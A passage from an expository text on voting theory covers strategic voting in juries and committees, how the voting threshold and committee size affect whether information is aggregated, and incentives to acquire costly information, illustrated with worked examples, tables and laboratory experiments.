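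| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

At the predicted rates, the uninformed students' votes almost exactly cancel the computer's. A group has 5.25 uninformed members on average, so when the jars are equally likely, a rate of 36% yields an average of 1.9 votes for jar 2 and a rate of 76% yields 4.0. The theory also predicts that all uninformed students abstain when jar 1 is slightly likelier and the computer casts no votes. If the other uninformed students abstain, an uninformed student should vote for jar 1 only if its probability is above 75%, because having exactly one informed colleague is twice as likely as having none.

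With four computer votes, 58% of the uninformed students voted for the jar they had reason to think less likely, and only 4% voted for the likelier one, which is hard to explain without some strategic thinking. If people simply voted more when they felt sure, uninformed students would abstain at even odds and favour jar 1 at 5/9, whatever the computer did. One result fits this simpler explanation. With no computer votes, a fifth of the uninformed voted for jar 1 when it was likelier, compared with almost nobody at even odds, though most of this difference came from one of the two sessions. The result with four computer votes does not prove that the students reasoned about being pivotal, since cancelling out plainly biased votes is a sensible rule of thumb that leads to the same behaviour.

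*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* confirmed most of this in a later experiment with larger electorates. Many uninformed voters abstained, and more of them voted against the partisans as the partisan imbalance grew. Electorates with no imbalance usually chose well, but accuracy fell further than the theory predicts as the imbalance increased.

Participants in another experiment were much more reluctant to abstain. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro ran an election on paper ballots with a small cost of voting. Uninformed participants therefore had two reasons to abstain, but 55% of them voted for a candidate. When the ballot offered an official "nil" option, 33% of the uninformed voted for a candidate and 21% chose nil. When voting was compulsory, 14% of the uninformed spoiled their ballots if there was no nil option, and 39%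 chose nil if there was one. Fitting a model of civic duty to these choices, Ambrus and colleagues estimate that 45% of participants dislike doing anything other than voting for a candidate, and that only 14% care about the payoff alone. The share of abstainers therefore seems to depend on the setting as well as on the inference, since students who had just played many rounds of a game with jars abstained more readily than people given something like a real ballot paper.

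### Identical members in different roles

Identical members can also use different voting strategies. In one example, Ann, Ben and Cara again vote under unanimity, their signals are right 80% of the time, and they share a threshold of doubt of 0.4. Ann and Ben always vote to convict, while Cara follows her signal.

Cara is always pivotal, so she learns nothing from being pivotal. Guilt is 80% likely after a g and 20% likely after an i, so she does best to follow her signal. Ann is pivotal only when Cara votes to convict, which means that Cara holds g. If Ann holds i, the two signals cancel and guilt is 50% likely, which is above 0.4, so she votes to convict. If she holds g, guilt is even more likely, so she votes to convict either way. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and nobody gains by changing her vote alone. Although the three members are identical, Cara is pivotal every time and Ann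 and Ben are each pivotal only half the time.

This jury uses one signal out of three, yet it does better than one whose members all use the same mixed strategy. Its expected loss is 0.100, against 0.124. With a threshold of 0.7, Ann would want to acquit on an i signal, which is why two jurors followed their signals in the earlier example. In general, m jurors follow their signals and everyone else always convicts if

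(p/(1−p))^(m−2) ≤ q/(1−q) ≤ (p/(1−p))^(m−1),

with even prior odds. The left side keeps a follower with an i signal from convicting, and the right side keeps the others from acquitting. The size of the jury does not appear, so a unanimous jury of any size that divides its roles in this way uses the same few signals.

Below unanimity, jurors who take different roles can undo much more of the loss from a badly chosen threshold. Suppose the twelve jurors of the recurring example need ten votes to convict. If five always vote to convict and seven follow their signals, the seven face a 5-of-7 rule, which is the right threshold for seven such jurors. None of the twelve has a reason to deviate. The jury convicts 0.47% of innocent defendants and acquits 15% of guilty ones, versus 0.45% and 24.5% in the symmetric equilibrium. Its expected loss is 0.0095, against 0.0143 in the symmetric equilibrium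 and 0.0027 under honest voting with a 7-of-12 threshold. As in the three-juror case, nothing determines which jurors take which role.

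## Does the threshold still matter when the committee is very large?

A badly chosen threshold makes a jury of twelve err much more often than necessary, but in a very large committee whose members want the same thing, the threshold hardly affects the verdict unless the rule is unanimity or close to it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved the large-committee result as Proposition 3 of their 1998 paper against unanimity. If conviction requires any fixed share of the votes strictly between 0 and 1, then in the responsive equilibrium the probabilities of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty both tend to zero as the jury grows.

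### Why an event that almost never happens still guides the vote

The proof assumes that members reason about being pivotal, although in a large committee they almost never are. As in a small committee, a lower chance of being pivotal reduces the gain from voting well but does not change which vote is better. Which vote is better depends on how many times more likely a member is to be pivotal if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent.

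This ratio stays within fixed limits at every committee size. In a responsive equilibrium, some members with g signals vote yes, so with even priors the ratio times p/(1−p) must be at least q/(1−q). Some members with i signals vote no, so the ratio times (1−p)/p must be at most q/(1−q). In the recurring example, with 80% signals and q = 0.9, the ratio lies between 2.25 and 36.

Suppose a committee needs 76% of the votes to convict, its members' signals are 70% accurate, and q = 0.5. When it grows from 100 members to 400, the chance that one vote decides falls from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 1.6 million, but being pivotal still favours guilt by exactly 7 to 3. With 100 members, the committee convicts 0.6% of the innocent and acquits 1% of the guilty. With 400, the chance of each error falls to about one in a million.

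The theorem applies to members who care only about the verdict, because in the larger committee even a slight dislike of voting against one's own judgement, as Laslier and Weibull assume, would outweigh the gain from doing so.

### How the vote settles around the threshold

Let a be the share of votes needed to convict. In a large committee, the ratio is roughly r^n, where

r = (x_G/x_I)^a · ((1−x_G)/(1−x_I))^(1−a).

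Since r^n has to stay within fixed limits however large n becomes, r must approach 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for a gives

a = ln((1−x_I)/(1−x_G)) / [ln(x_G/x_I) + ln((1−x_I)/(1−x_G))].

This value always lies between x_I and x_G. If the threshold were as high as x_G, a close vote would be what one expects from a guilty defendant, and so strong evidence of guilt. If it were as low as x_I, a close vote would be strong evidence of innocence. Somewhere in between, a close vote favors neither. By the law of large numbers, a large committee's yes share then ends up above the threshold if the defendant is guilty and below it if he is innocent.

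Suppose signals are 70% accurate and members with i signals vote to convict half the time. Then each member votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability x_G = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and an innocent one with probability x_I = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the formula gives a threshold of about 76%.

When a committee of 100 needs 76 votes to convict, members with i signals have reason to vote to convict about half the time. If all members followed their signals, a pivotal member would know that the others had 75 g signals and 24 i signals, and she would vote to convict whatever her own signal. If members with i signals voted to convict 60% of the time, being pivotal would favour innocence by almost 200 to 1, and those members would want to acquit. In equilibrium they vote to convict 48% of the time if q is 0.5 and 44% if q is 0.9. With 10,000 members, both figures are 50%, so members'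 caution no longer noticeably affects how they vote.

Here strategic voting prevents the errors that the threshold would otherwise cause. If everyone followed their signals, only 70% would vote to convict a guilty defendant, and a large committee that needs 76% would acquit almost every defendant.

The threshold does affect how large the committee has to be. A higher threshold brings the two yes-rates closer together, so it takes more votes to tell them apart. With 70% accurate signals, large committees behave as follows.

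| Share needed to convict | Members with i who convict | Yes votes if guilty | Yes votes if innocent | Members needed to match 100 under simple majority (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 100 |
| 2/3 | 31% | 79% | 52% | 200 |
| 76% | 50% | 85% | 65% | 310 |
| 90% | 79% | 94% | 85% | 880 |
| 99% | 98% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 9,700 |

Under unanimity, a = 1 and the "no" votes drop out of the formula. Then r = 1 requires x_G = x_I, which happens only when everybody votes yes. As the committee grows, both yes-rates therefore climb to 100% instead of settling on either side of the threshold, and the error probabilities stay above fixed limits.

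A rule that allows a fixed number of dissenters has the same defect, because that number's share of the jury shrinks toward zero as the jury grows. In the recurring example, a very large jury that convicts with up to five dissenters acquits 14% of the guilty and convicts 0.5% of the innocent. These error rates are much lower than under unanimity, but adding jurors does not eliminate them.

### Voters who want different things

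In *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) studied two-candidate elections in which voters differ in their preferences as well as their private information. They judge an election by whether it produces the result the same voters would produce if they pooled all their private information, a standard they call full information equivalence.

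They assume that an unknown state, which can take a continuous range of values, affects every voter's view of the candidates. Each voter has an independent noisy signal about the state. Preferences vary widely and are private, but everyone knows how they are distributed. The crucial assumption is that a change in the state moves all voters in the same direction, even if some need a larger change than others before they switch. Under these assumptions, a large election provably chooses the candidate voters would choose if they knew the state, whatever share of the vote the rule requires.

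Bhattacharya (2007), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, sets out a two-state version that is easier to follow. Suppose a town is voting on a bypass that is equally likely to be cheap or expensive, and the bypass needs 60% of the votes. Three voters in ten want it at either price and three in ten oppose it at either price. The other four want it only if it is cheap, and how likely a low price must be for them to support it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Signals about the price are 70% accurate.

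Everyone draws the same inference from being pivotal, so let b be the probability that the bypass is cheap, given only that a vote is pivotal. Each undecided voter updates b using her own signal and compares the result with the probability she requires. If the probability she requires lies between the beliefs that the two signals would give her, her vote depends on her signal. Otherwise, she votes the same way whichever signal she receives.

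As b rises from 0 to 1, support for the bypass rises from 30% to 70% whether it is cheap or expensive. At any value in between, support is somewhat higher if the bypass is cheap, because more voters then have encouraging signals. In equilibrium, unless b is 0 or 1, voters cannot be certain of the price from the fact that their vote is pivotal. In a large town, b must therefore be at a value where the 60% threshold falls between the two levels of support. This value is 0.78, at which 62% vote for a cheap bypass and 58% for an expensive one. Only about 12% of the town votes on its signals, but with 10,000 voters the probability of the wrong result is still less than 1 in 100,000.

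If everyone knew the price, 70% would support a cheap bypass and 30% an expensive one, so full information would give the same result. Under a 75% rule, the bypass fails at either price, both with full information and in equilibrium. In equilibrium, support falls short by less if the bypass is cheap, so a pivotal voter becomes almost certain that it is cheap. Support then approaches 70% at either price, which is still too low.

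When voters disagree, the threshold determines whose preferences prevail, but the group can still use its information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a candidate who needs x percent of the vote to win almost surely gets very close to x percent, so the vote count is a poor guide to opinion.

They also show that the share of voters whose vote depends on their signal tends to zero. With a continuous range of states, a pivotal voter can work out almost exactly which state would produce a close vote, so her signal adds little, and only voters who are nearly indifferent at that state respond to their signals. Their number must still grow with the electorate, because if their votes made too little difference to stand out from chance variation, a close vote would be consistent with many states, voters would be less sure of the state, and more of them would use their signals.

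### When nobody knows how many will vote

In a real election, people do not know how many others will vote, and turnout may depend on the state of the world that voters are trying to judge. *Extended Poisson Games and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Myerson, 1994) models the number of voters as a Poisson distribution whose mean can differ between states. As restated in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2022), Myerson's theorem is that under simple majority there is always an equilibrium in which a large electorate of voters with common aims almost surely chooses correctly.

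Random turnout also removes the equilibria in which everyone ignores the evidence because no single vote can change the outcome. In a Poisson election there is always some chance that only a few people vote, so every vote is pivotal with positive probability.

Ekmekci and Lauermann prove that if expected turnout is the same in both states, and the strongest signals could sway a voter deciding alone, every equilibrium of a large election is good. If expected turnout differs even slightly, there are also bad equilibria, in which the alternative suited to the low-turnout state wins in both. They attribute these to a "participation curse": a vote is more likely to be pivotal when fewer people vote. The bad equilibria remain even if voters can abstain.

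Suppose 1,000 people are expected to vote if A is the better choice and 500 if B is. Each voter's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, which favours A by (1−s)/s to 1. In one such equilibrium, a voter backs B unless her own signal favours A by at least about 24 to 1. A then gets 8% of the votes when it is better and 0.2% when it is worse, so B's expected margin is about 840 votes if A is better and 500 if B is. A tie is about equally likely in either state, because A's share is smaller when B is better but fewer people vote.

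The chance of such a tie is around 1 in 10^200. The figure is this small because the calculation treats each yes-rate as known exactly, as in Brennan's example of a national election. Voters with the slightest doubt about the model would attribute a tie to some other cause, so this equilibrium is hard to take seriously as a prediction. But doubt about yes-rates creates other problems.

### When voters are unsure what the signals mean

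Mandler (2012), *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, assumes voters are slightly unsure how likely a signal is to point to the better candidate. The wrong candidate can then win with probability close to one, however little the model differs from the standard version.

Suppose an electorate wants to choose the better of two candidates, A and B, by simple majority, and each is equally likely to be better. In 99% of elections, 70% of voters receive a signal favouring the better candidate. In the remaining 1%, the share of signals favouring A is always above 90% if A is better, but can be anything from 0 to 100% if B is better.

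There is an equilibrium in which voters with signals for B always vote for B, while those with signals for A vote for A only 56% of the time. A tie then requires about 90% of the signals to favour A. In a large electorate that practically never happens in an ordinary election, so a pivotal voter concludes that she is in an unusual one, at the boundary where either candidate may be better. She already believes that about 90% of the signals favour A, so she learns almost nothing more from her own signal and is willing to vote as described. When A is better in an ordinary election, 70% of voters have signals for A and 56% of those vote for A, so A gets 39% of the votes and loses.

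The same electorate has another equilibrium that elects the right candidate in ordinary elections, so Mandler's result shows only that elections can go wrong. It is the counterpart of Acharya and Meirowitz's argument, in which a tiny doubt about how others vote made sincere voting rational. In both, a single vote decides the outcome so rarely that a small doubt can change what voters should infer when it does.

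Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a similar failure when voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. If the town in the example did not know how many people wanted the bypass at any price, a close vote could mean either that the bypass was cheap or that it was expensive and had many firm supporters.

Sometimes no way of voting can lead a committee to the right decision. *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2022) gives a condition for when voting can aggregate members' information, and the following example fails it. Suppose a central bank committee should change its interest rate if inflation is too high or too low, and members' signals are "high" or "low". The share of "high" signals is 80% if inflation is too high, 20% if it is too low and 50% if it is on target. However members vote on each signal, the expected share of votes for a change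 when inflation is on target is halfway between its values in the other two cases, so it cannot be below the threshold there and above it in both of the others. The members could reach the right decision by counting their signals openly, but not through a single yes-or-no vote.

### When the same news pushes voters apart

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's assumption that the state shifts everyone's preferences in the same direction fails when a policy creates winners and losers and nobody knows which group will win. Bhattacharya's example is an isolated country voting on whether to join the World Trade Organization. If its comparative advantage is in industry, industrial workers want to join and farmers don't, and if it is in agriculture, their preferences are reversed.

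Suppose 60% of voters are industrial workers, 40% are farmers, a majority decides, and signals are 80% accurate. Each voter wants to join if the chance that her own sector benefits exceeds her cutoff, and these cutoffs are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Fully informed voters would join exactly when the advantage lies in industry. One equilibrium produces that result, with 55% voting to join if the advantage lies in industry and 45% if it lies in agriculture.

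In another equilibrium, everyone infers from being pivotal that the advantage lies in agriculture. Nearly all the farmers vote to join, the workers vote against, and the proposal gets about 40% of the vote. Only a few farmers still vote on their signals, and more of them vote to join if agriculture really has the advantage. The yes share is then slightly closer to one half, which in a large electorate makes a tie far more likely than if industry has the advantage. This justifies everyone's inference. The country stays out even when 60% of its voters would benefit from joining.

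The argument would still hold if farmers were 5% of the electorate. Bhattacharya proves that the failure depends only on the existence of both opposed groups, not on their sizes or the accuracy of the signals. In the 2013 published version, Bhattacharya concludes that success is guaranteed only if preferences closely resemble a jury's. In the 2007 version, Bhattacharya also says that opposed groups are normal when an election is about several issues.

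An interested party may be able to cause such failures deliberately. Heese and Lauermann's *The Bayes Correlated Equilibria of Large Elections* shows that someone who can give voters additional information can choose any outcome for each state and create an equilibrium that produces it, without knowing in detail what the voters want.

### Voters who act together

In all these equilibria, no voter gains by changing her vote alone, but this is a weak requirement when a single vote almost never changes the outcome. In the trade example, suppose a third of the industrial workers, 20% of the electorate, agree to vote on their signals. If the advantage lies in industry, 80% of them vote to join, which raises the total in favour from 40% to 56%. If it lies in agriculture, 20% of them do, and the total is 44%. The country then makes the decision a majority would want if it knew the facts, so a modest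 amount of organisation is enough to upset the bad equilibrium.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea to electorates made up of supporters who always want a proposal, opponents who never do, and contingent voters who want it in only one state of the world. In large electorates, there are always strategies from which no group of any size can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating together, and all such strategies lead to the decision that an informed electorate would make.

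In their three-voter example, one voter always accepts, one always rejects, and the contingent third follows her signal. This is an ordinary equilibrium, but the voters can improve on it by changing their votes together. With 80% accurate signals and even priors, the contingent voter gets the decision she wants 80% of the time. If all three followed their signals, she would get it 89.6% of the time, and the other two would lose nothing because the proposal would pass equally often.

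Groups don't need the exact mixtures of the symmetric equilibrium either. In another of their examples, a policy on a virus needs 60% of the votes. Supporters make up 20% of voters, opponents 30% and contingent voters 50%. A contingent voter gets an alarming signal 80% of the time if the risk is high and 60% if it is low. If these voters follow their signals, the policy gets exactly 60% on average when the risk is high, so it fails about half the time. If those with reassuring signals vote for the policy a quarter of the time, it gets 62.5% on average when the risk is high and 55% when it is low. With any proportion between zero and one half, a large electorate would almost always pass the policy when the risk is high and reject it when the risk is low.

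Coalitions are less helpful when two groups want opposite things in every state, because the minority can organise too. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025), a majority of doves supports an economic policy only if it raises inflation, and a minority of hawks supports it only if it doesn't. For each size of the majority, the paper derives a limit on the share of voters who can coordinate. Below that limit, there is a stable way of voting that almost surely gives the majority what it would want if informed, but at the limit there is none.

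The majority's preferred choice is stable only if it wins more than half of the expected votes in both states even after a coalition of the permitted size has switched sides. The majority therefore votes to make its margin as wide as it can in both states at once. The limit on coalition size stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half, so a slim majority is safe from a minority that cannot organise widely. More accurate signals raise the limit. But the theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, and unlike the 2023 result it does not rule out bad ones.

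## How does the threshold affect the effort members put into learning?

Large committees get the right answer when all their members have private information. In practice, members have to get that information by reading the file or following the testimony, and a member whose vote almost never decides the outcome has little reason to make the effort.

### What a signal is worth

Take even priors, q = 0.5 and simple majority in a committee of odd size whose other members follow their signals. If a member is not pivotal, her signal is worth nothing. If she is pivotal, the other votes cancel, so a guess is right half the time and her signal is right with probability p. A wrong verdict costs 0.5, so the signal is worth

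Pr(pivotal) · (p − ½) / 2.

The table applies this to signals that are right 70% of the time. The last two columns assume a signal costs 0.02, which is 4% of the loss from a wrong verdict.

| Members | Chance of being pivotal if all follow signals | Most that the last member would pay | Members who pay at a cost of 0.02 | Committee is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.042 | 100% | 78% |
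| 5 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 100% | 84% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 93% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 69% | 81% |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 50% | 76% |
| 17 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0% | 50% |

In a committee of seven, the last member would gain only 0.019 from learning if the other six had all paid to learn, so she would not pay. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member pays with a probability that makes the chance of being pivotal 0.2, and guesses if she has not paid. With 17 members, the chance of being pivotal is below 0.2 even if everyone else guesses, so nobody pays and the verdict is no better than a coin toss.

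Mukhopadhaya (2003) gives examples in which a large committee does worse than a small one because its members free ride. In a committee of five, a signal that one member acquires is worth 0.026 to each member, or 0.13 in total, but she considers only her own 0.026 when deciding whether to acquire it. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) lists both problems among the defects of majority rule, which rewards learning only when a member is pivotal and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

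### Thresholds that make a signal worthless

The value of a signal depends on whether it can change the member's vote, as well as on her chance of being pivotal. In the recurring example under unanimity, a juror in the symmetric equilibrium is pivotal 19% of the time, about eight times as often as under the 7-of-12 rule. Yet her signal is worth nothing to her, because she is indifferent between the two votes after an i signal and votes to convict after a g signal. She would do just as well by ignoring the trial and always voting to convict. The same is true at every threshold where members with one of the signals randomise. If getting a signal takes any effort, these are no longer equilibria. This result depends on there being only two signals. When evidence comes in degrees, only a juror exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so paying attention still has some value.

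Some jurors can still put effort into getting signals and follow them, while each of the others always votes the same way. The jurors who make this effort then form a smaller committee, whose threshold has to be right for its size. This limits how many jurors can have a reason to make the effort.

| Votes needed to convict | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jurors who can have reason to pay | 12 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
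| They all pay if a signal costs less than | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0031 | 0.0051 | 0.0080 |

Under unanimity, no more than three of the twelve jurors will make the effort to get a signal, however small that effort is. The 7-of-12 rule can motivate all twelve, but only if the effort is equivalent to less than about a thousandth of the loss from a wrongful conviction. At an effort of 0.005, five jurors can have reason to get a signal at any threshold from 7 to 11, and the expected loss from the verdict is 0.016 in each case. Unanimity still motivates three, with an expected loss of 0.028. When learning takes effort, the choice among thresholds from 7 to 11 therefore matters less, and unanimity is still worse than any of them.

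### Choosing the size and the threshold together

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studies which committee a designer should set up when members must make an effort to get their signals. The main result is that, regardless of members' preferences and how much effort a signal takes, a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's signal is accurate enough.

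This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that poor signals call for a higher threshold. That finding was for a jury of fixed size, but the designer in Persico's model can change the size.

No member would put effort into getting a signal and then ignore it, so every member who gets one votes according to it. Members who don't get a signal contribute nothing to the decision. The threshold must therefore make it rational for members to vote on their signals, and this threshold also makes the best use of those signals. Li and Suen (2009) report in *Decision-making in Committees* that Persico finds the best k-of-n rule always has such a threshold.

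Now compare a k-of-n committee with one that has two more members and needs one more vote. Both convict when g signals outnumber i signals by at least the same number, so if the threshold is right for one committee it is right for the other. The extra pair of members changes the value of each member's signal by a factor of

p(1−p) · n(n+1) / (k(n+1−k)).

If this factor is above one, the larger committee has more signals and gives each member a stronger reason to learn. The smaller committee therefore cannot be the best one if two more people are available. This result does not depend on q or the cost of learning, because neither appears in the factor.

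Suppose a committee of five must be unanimous to convict, each member's signal is 70% accurate, and members consider a wrongful conviction 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Adding two members and requiring six votes out of seven makes a signal 1.26 times as valuable to each member, so members would be willing to put up to 26% more effort into getting one. The larger committee would convict 33% of guilty defendants instead of 17%, and 0.4% of innocent ones instead of 0.2%, which these members consider an improvement. Adding another two members and requiring seven votes out of nine would multiply the value of a signal by 0.98, so it would not strengthen the incentive further.

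In large committees, the condition is essentially that the required share of votes should not exceed p, the probability that a signal is right. A rule that needs 90% of the votes can be best only if signals are right at least 90% of the time. Unanimity can be best for a jury of twelve only if signals are at least 92% accurate and a wrongful conviction is more than 20 billion times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so in this model nobody with ordinary preferences would choose it. Persico (2000) adds in an earlier version of the work, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, that the results still hold when members differ.

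The answer can change when the designer also chooses the members. Zhao (2018) finds in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* that a more polarised committee learns more under a given rule, and that a designer who picks both the members and the rule chooses unanimity. In the committee this designer picks, one member leans moderately towards one decision and casts the decisive vote. All the others are strongly opposed to her and serve as sources of information.

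### Wasting evidence to motivate members

Persico compares only rules with a fixed threshold. *Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) allows any rule that turns members' reports into a probability of conviction. If a committee makes the best use of its signals, all its members will acquire one only if the last signal reduces the expected loss by at least its cost. In the recurring example, the twelfth signal reduces the loss by 0.0007. If a signal costs 0.001, eleven jurors will acquire one and the twelfth will always vote to acquit, which leaves an expected loss of 0.0034.

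Suppose the court announces that when exactly seven jurors report g, it will acquit at random 9% of the time. A juror's report can now decide the verdict as the eighth g, not only as the seventh. The evidence of guilt is much stronger with eight, so a juror who always reports i does more damage. All twelve jurors therefore have reason to acquire a signal. The random acquittals go against the evidence and raise the loss a little, but the extra signal lowers it by more, and the loss falls to 0.0028.

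Gerardi and Yariv prove that when signals take little enough effort to acquire and more people are available than the ordinary rule can motivate, the best rule always wastes some evidence in this way. It sometimes convicts even when nobody reports g, if signals are so weak that only unanimous g reports justify conviction and take slightly too much effort for everyone to acquire one. A juror who skips the trial and reports i then risks helping to convict a defendant against whom there is no evidence.

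No court could openly follow such a rule, and even a less bizarre one requires a committee to keep its promise to decide against evidence it has seen. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, doubt that committees can usually keep such a promise, especially when the members talk to each other and want the same thing.

Li and Suen describe a milder form of waste, which Li proposed in 2001. Members choose how precise their evidence will be, everyone sees the evidence, and the committee sets a standard of proof in advance. If the committee leans towards a proposal, it should require somewhat more evidence for it than its members would want once they have seen the evidence. Members who fear rejecting a good proposal then have more reason to collect evidence in its favour. Raising the standard slightly above the level that is best for the evidence collected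 does almost no harm to the decision, and the benefit of the extra effort is larger. The best increase is greater in larger committees, because their members free ride more.

Li and Suen suggest that this helps explain why criminal trials demand stronger proof than civil ones, since criminal juries are usually larger. A simpler explanation is that people regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrong decision about money, and the difference between criminal and civil trials is no reason to prefer Li and Suen's explanation.

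### Paying the experts

Some committees consist of hired experts who don't care about the decision itself. *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) models an employer who pays all members equally, based on what the committee chose and what turned out to be true. For any committee size and prior, getting every member to learn costs the employer least when the payments lead the committee to decide by simple majority, and most when they lead it to require unanimity. A member can be pivotal in C(n−1, k−1) ways, and this number is largest when k is near the middle of its range.

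For three experts who are right 80% of the time, each member's expected pay has to be about 9 times the cost of learning under majority rule and about 43 times under unanimity. An employer who considers one kind of mistake worse than the other should therefore choose a threshold somewhat closer to simple majority than the one that would make the best use of the signals.

Recent work also considers unequal votes. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), a lobbyist who wants a policy adopted can also supply information, and the best voting rule lets the member who is hardest to persuade decide alone. The lobbyist knows that she would otherwise find out for herself, so he tells her what she would have learned, and no member has to put effort into learning. This result requires an outsider who is eager to inform the committee, which a jury room lacks. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*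 (Beccuti, 2026) studies delegated voting in blockchain networks, where a representative's effort determines both the weight of her vote and her share of a fixed budget.

### How much an oversized committee loses

Koriyama and Szentes argue that making a committee too large usually does little harm, despite free riding. In their model, members decide separately whether to make the effort to get a signal, and the committee then pools all the signals and makes the best decision based on them. Up to a certain committee size, every member gets a signal. The best committee is either that size or one member larger. Any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, gives society a better result, after accounting for the effort spent on signals, than a committee two members smaller than the best size. Someone unsure how good the evidence will be should therefore err towards a large committee.

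The proof requires the value of additional signals to fall by a smaller proportion each time. Values of 16, 4, 2 and 1.4 for successive signals would meet this condition, because they fall by 75%, then 50%, then 30%. Koriyama and Szentes show that the condition holds for normally distributed evidence if members would be indifferent between the two decisions without any evidence, or if the evidence is precise enough.

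It fails for the g and i signals of the standard jury model. With even priors and equally bad mistakes, a second signal can at most produce a tie, so it does not improve the decision, but a third does. Koriyama and Szentes consider evidence of varying strength more realistic, and few jurors leave a trial with exactly one of two possible impressions. Still, their reassuring result does not cover the model behind most results on thresholds.

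It also assumes that members who have learned nothing do no harm. Suppose a signal is always right and costs 8% of the value of a correct decision. A single decision-maker would buy it and never make a mistake. If thirteen people must vote and the majority decides, each buys it only 24% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the group is right 81% of the time. If the thirteen could pool what they had learned, they would buy even less often, but the group would be right 93% of the time, because guesses could not outvote a member who knew the answer.

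### Electorates that learn almost nothing

In an election with a million voters, no one will put much effort into learning. In 2006 César Martinelli found that voters who can choose to learn a very small amount can still do well collectively, as long as learning the first little bit takes almost no effort.

Suppose a voter is right with probability ½ + x, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If learning costs 0.1x², so that certainty would cost 0.025, each of a million voters learns just enough to be right 50.07% of the time. The majority is then right about 92% of the time. Adding more voters doesn't improve this, because each voter learns less, which exactly offsets the extra votes. If learning instead costs 0.2x³, certainty costs the same but small amounts of information cost much less. The majority is then right 99.6% of the time with 10,000 voters and 99.95% with a million.

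Koriyama and Szentes object that learning usually has a fixed cost. For example, a voter pays the full price of a newspaper even if she barely reads it. Martinelli's later work supports this objection by showing that nobody in a large electorate learns anything if every voter's cost is above some minimum.

*Costly information acquisition: Better to toss a coin?* (Triossi, 2009) shows that unequal skill can also undo the result. Learning a little takes almost no effort for the most skilled voters and more for everyone else. As the number of voters, n, grows, a smaller share of them find it worthwhile to learn, and those who do learn less. If both the share who learn and the amount each learns shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the average voter's edge over a guess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A majority needs an average edge of about 1/√n to do noticeably better than chance, so the probability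 of electing the better candidate approaches one half.

Triossi's model also has no equilibrium in which any voter learns in a large electorate, unless the expected stakes in the two states are exactly equal. Making learning easier for skilled voters can solve this, but only if learning is also easy for slightly less skilled voters. Restricting the vote to the most competent or educating everyone else can also solve it, and Triossi prefers the interpretation that favors education.

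### What people pay in the laboratory

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (*Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, 2016) tested how group size affects learning with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of 3, 7 or 13 had to identify which of two jars the computer had assigned to them. Each student could buy the right to draw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right jar either 70% of the time or always. Everyone then had to vote, and each member earned 100 points if the majority was right. Students played 25 rounds and changed groups each round.

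| Group size | Accuracy of a ball | Cost in points | Predicted to buy | Bought | Group predicted to be right | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 70% | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 70% | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 7 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
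| 7 | 100% | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When the ball was always right, students bought about as often as predicted and bought less in larger groups. When it was right 70% of the time, groups of three bought less often than predicted at costs of 5 and 8 points, and students bought more often than predicted in every other case. At 8 points, the prediction was that nobody in a group of seven or thirteen would buy a ball, but about half did. The larger groups were therefore right more often than the smaller ones. After subtracting what they spent on balls, students earned an average of about 60 points in groups of three, 67 in groups of seven and 72 in groups of thirteen.

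Students may have ignored the other voters and thought only about whether a ball would help them guess. That can't be the whole explanation, because a 70% accurate ball is worth 20 points to someone deciding alone, and 27% of students paid 25 points for one. In groups of seven where a ball cost 8 points, the share of students buying fell only from 52% in the first half of the session to 50% in the second, even though students saw after every round how many others had bought. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern best with a model in which people make random errors and dislike risk.

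The stakes were small, and a fee of eight cents may not discourage people the way hours of reading would. The experiment also used only majority rule, so it tests the predictions about committee size but not those about the threshold. In other experiments, according to Bhattacharya and colleagues, Großer and Seebauer found that people buy more information when they have to vote than when they may abstain, and Mechtenberg and Tyran found that people buy more when they petitioned for the vote themselves than when someone else imposed it.

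## Do people vote as the theory says?

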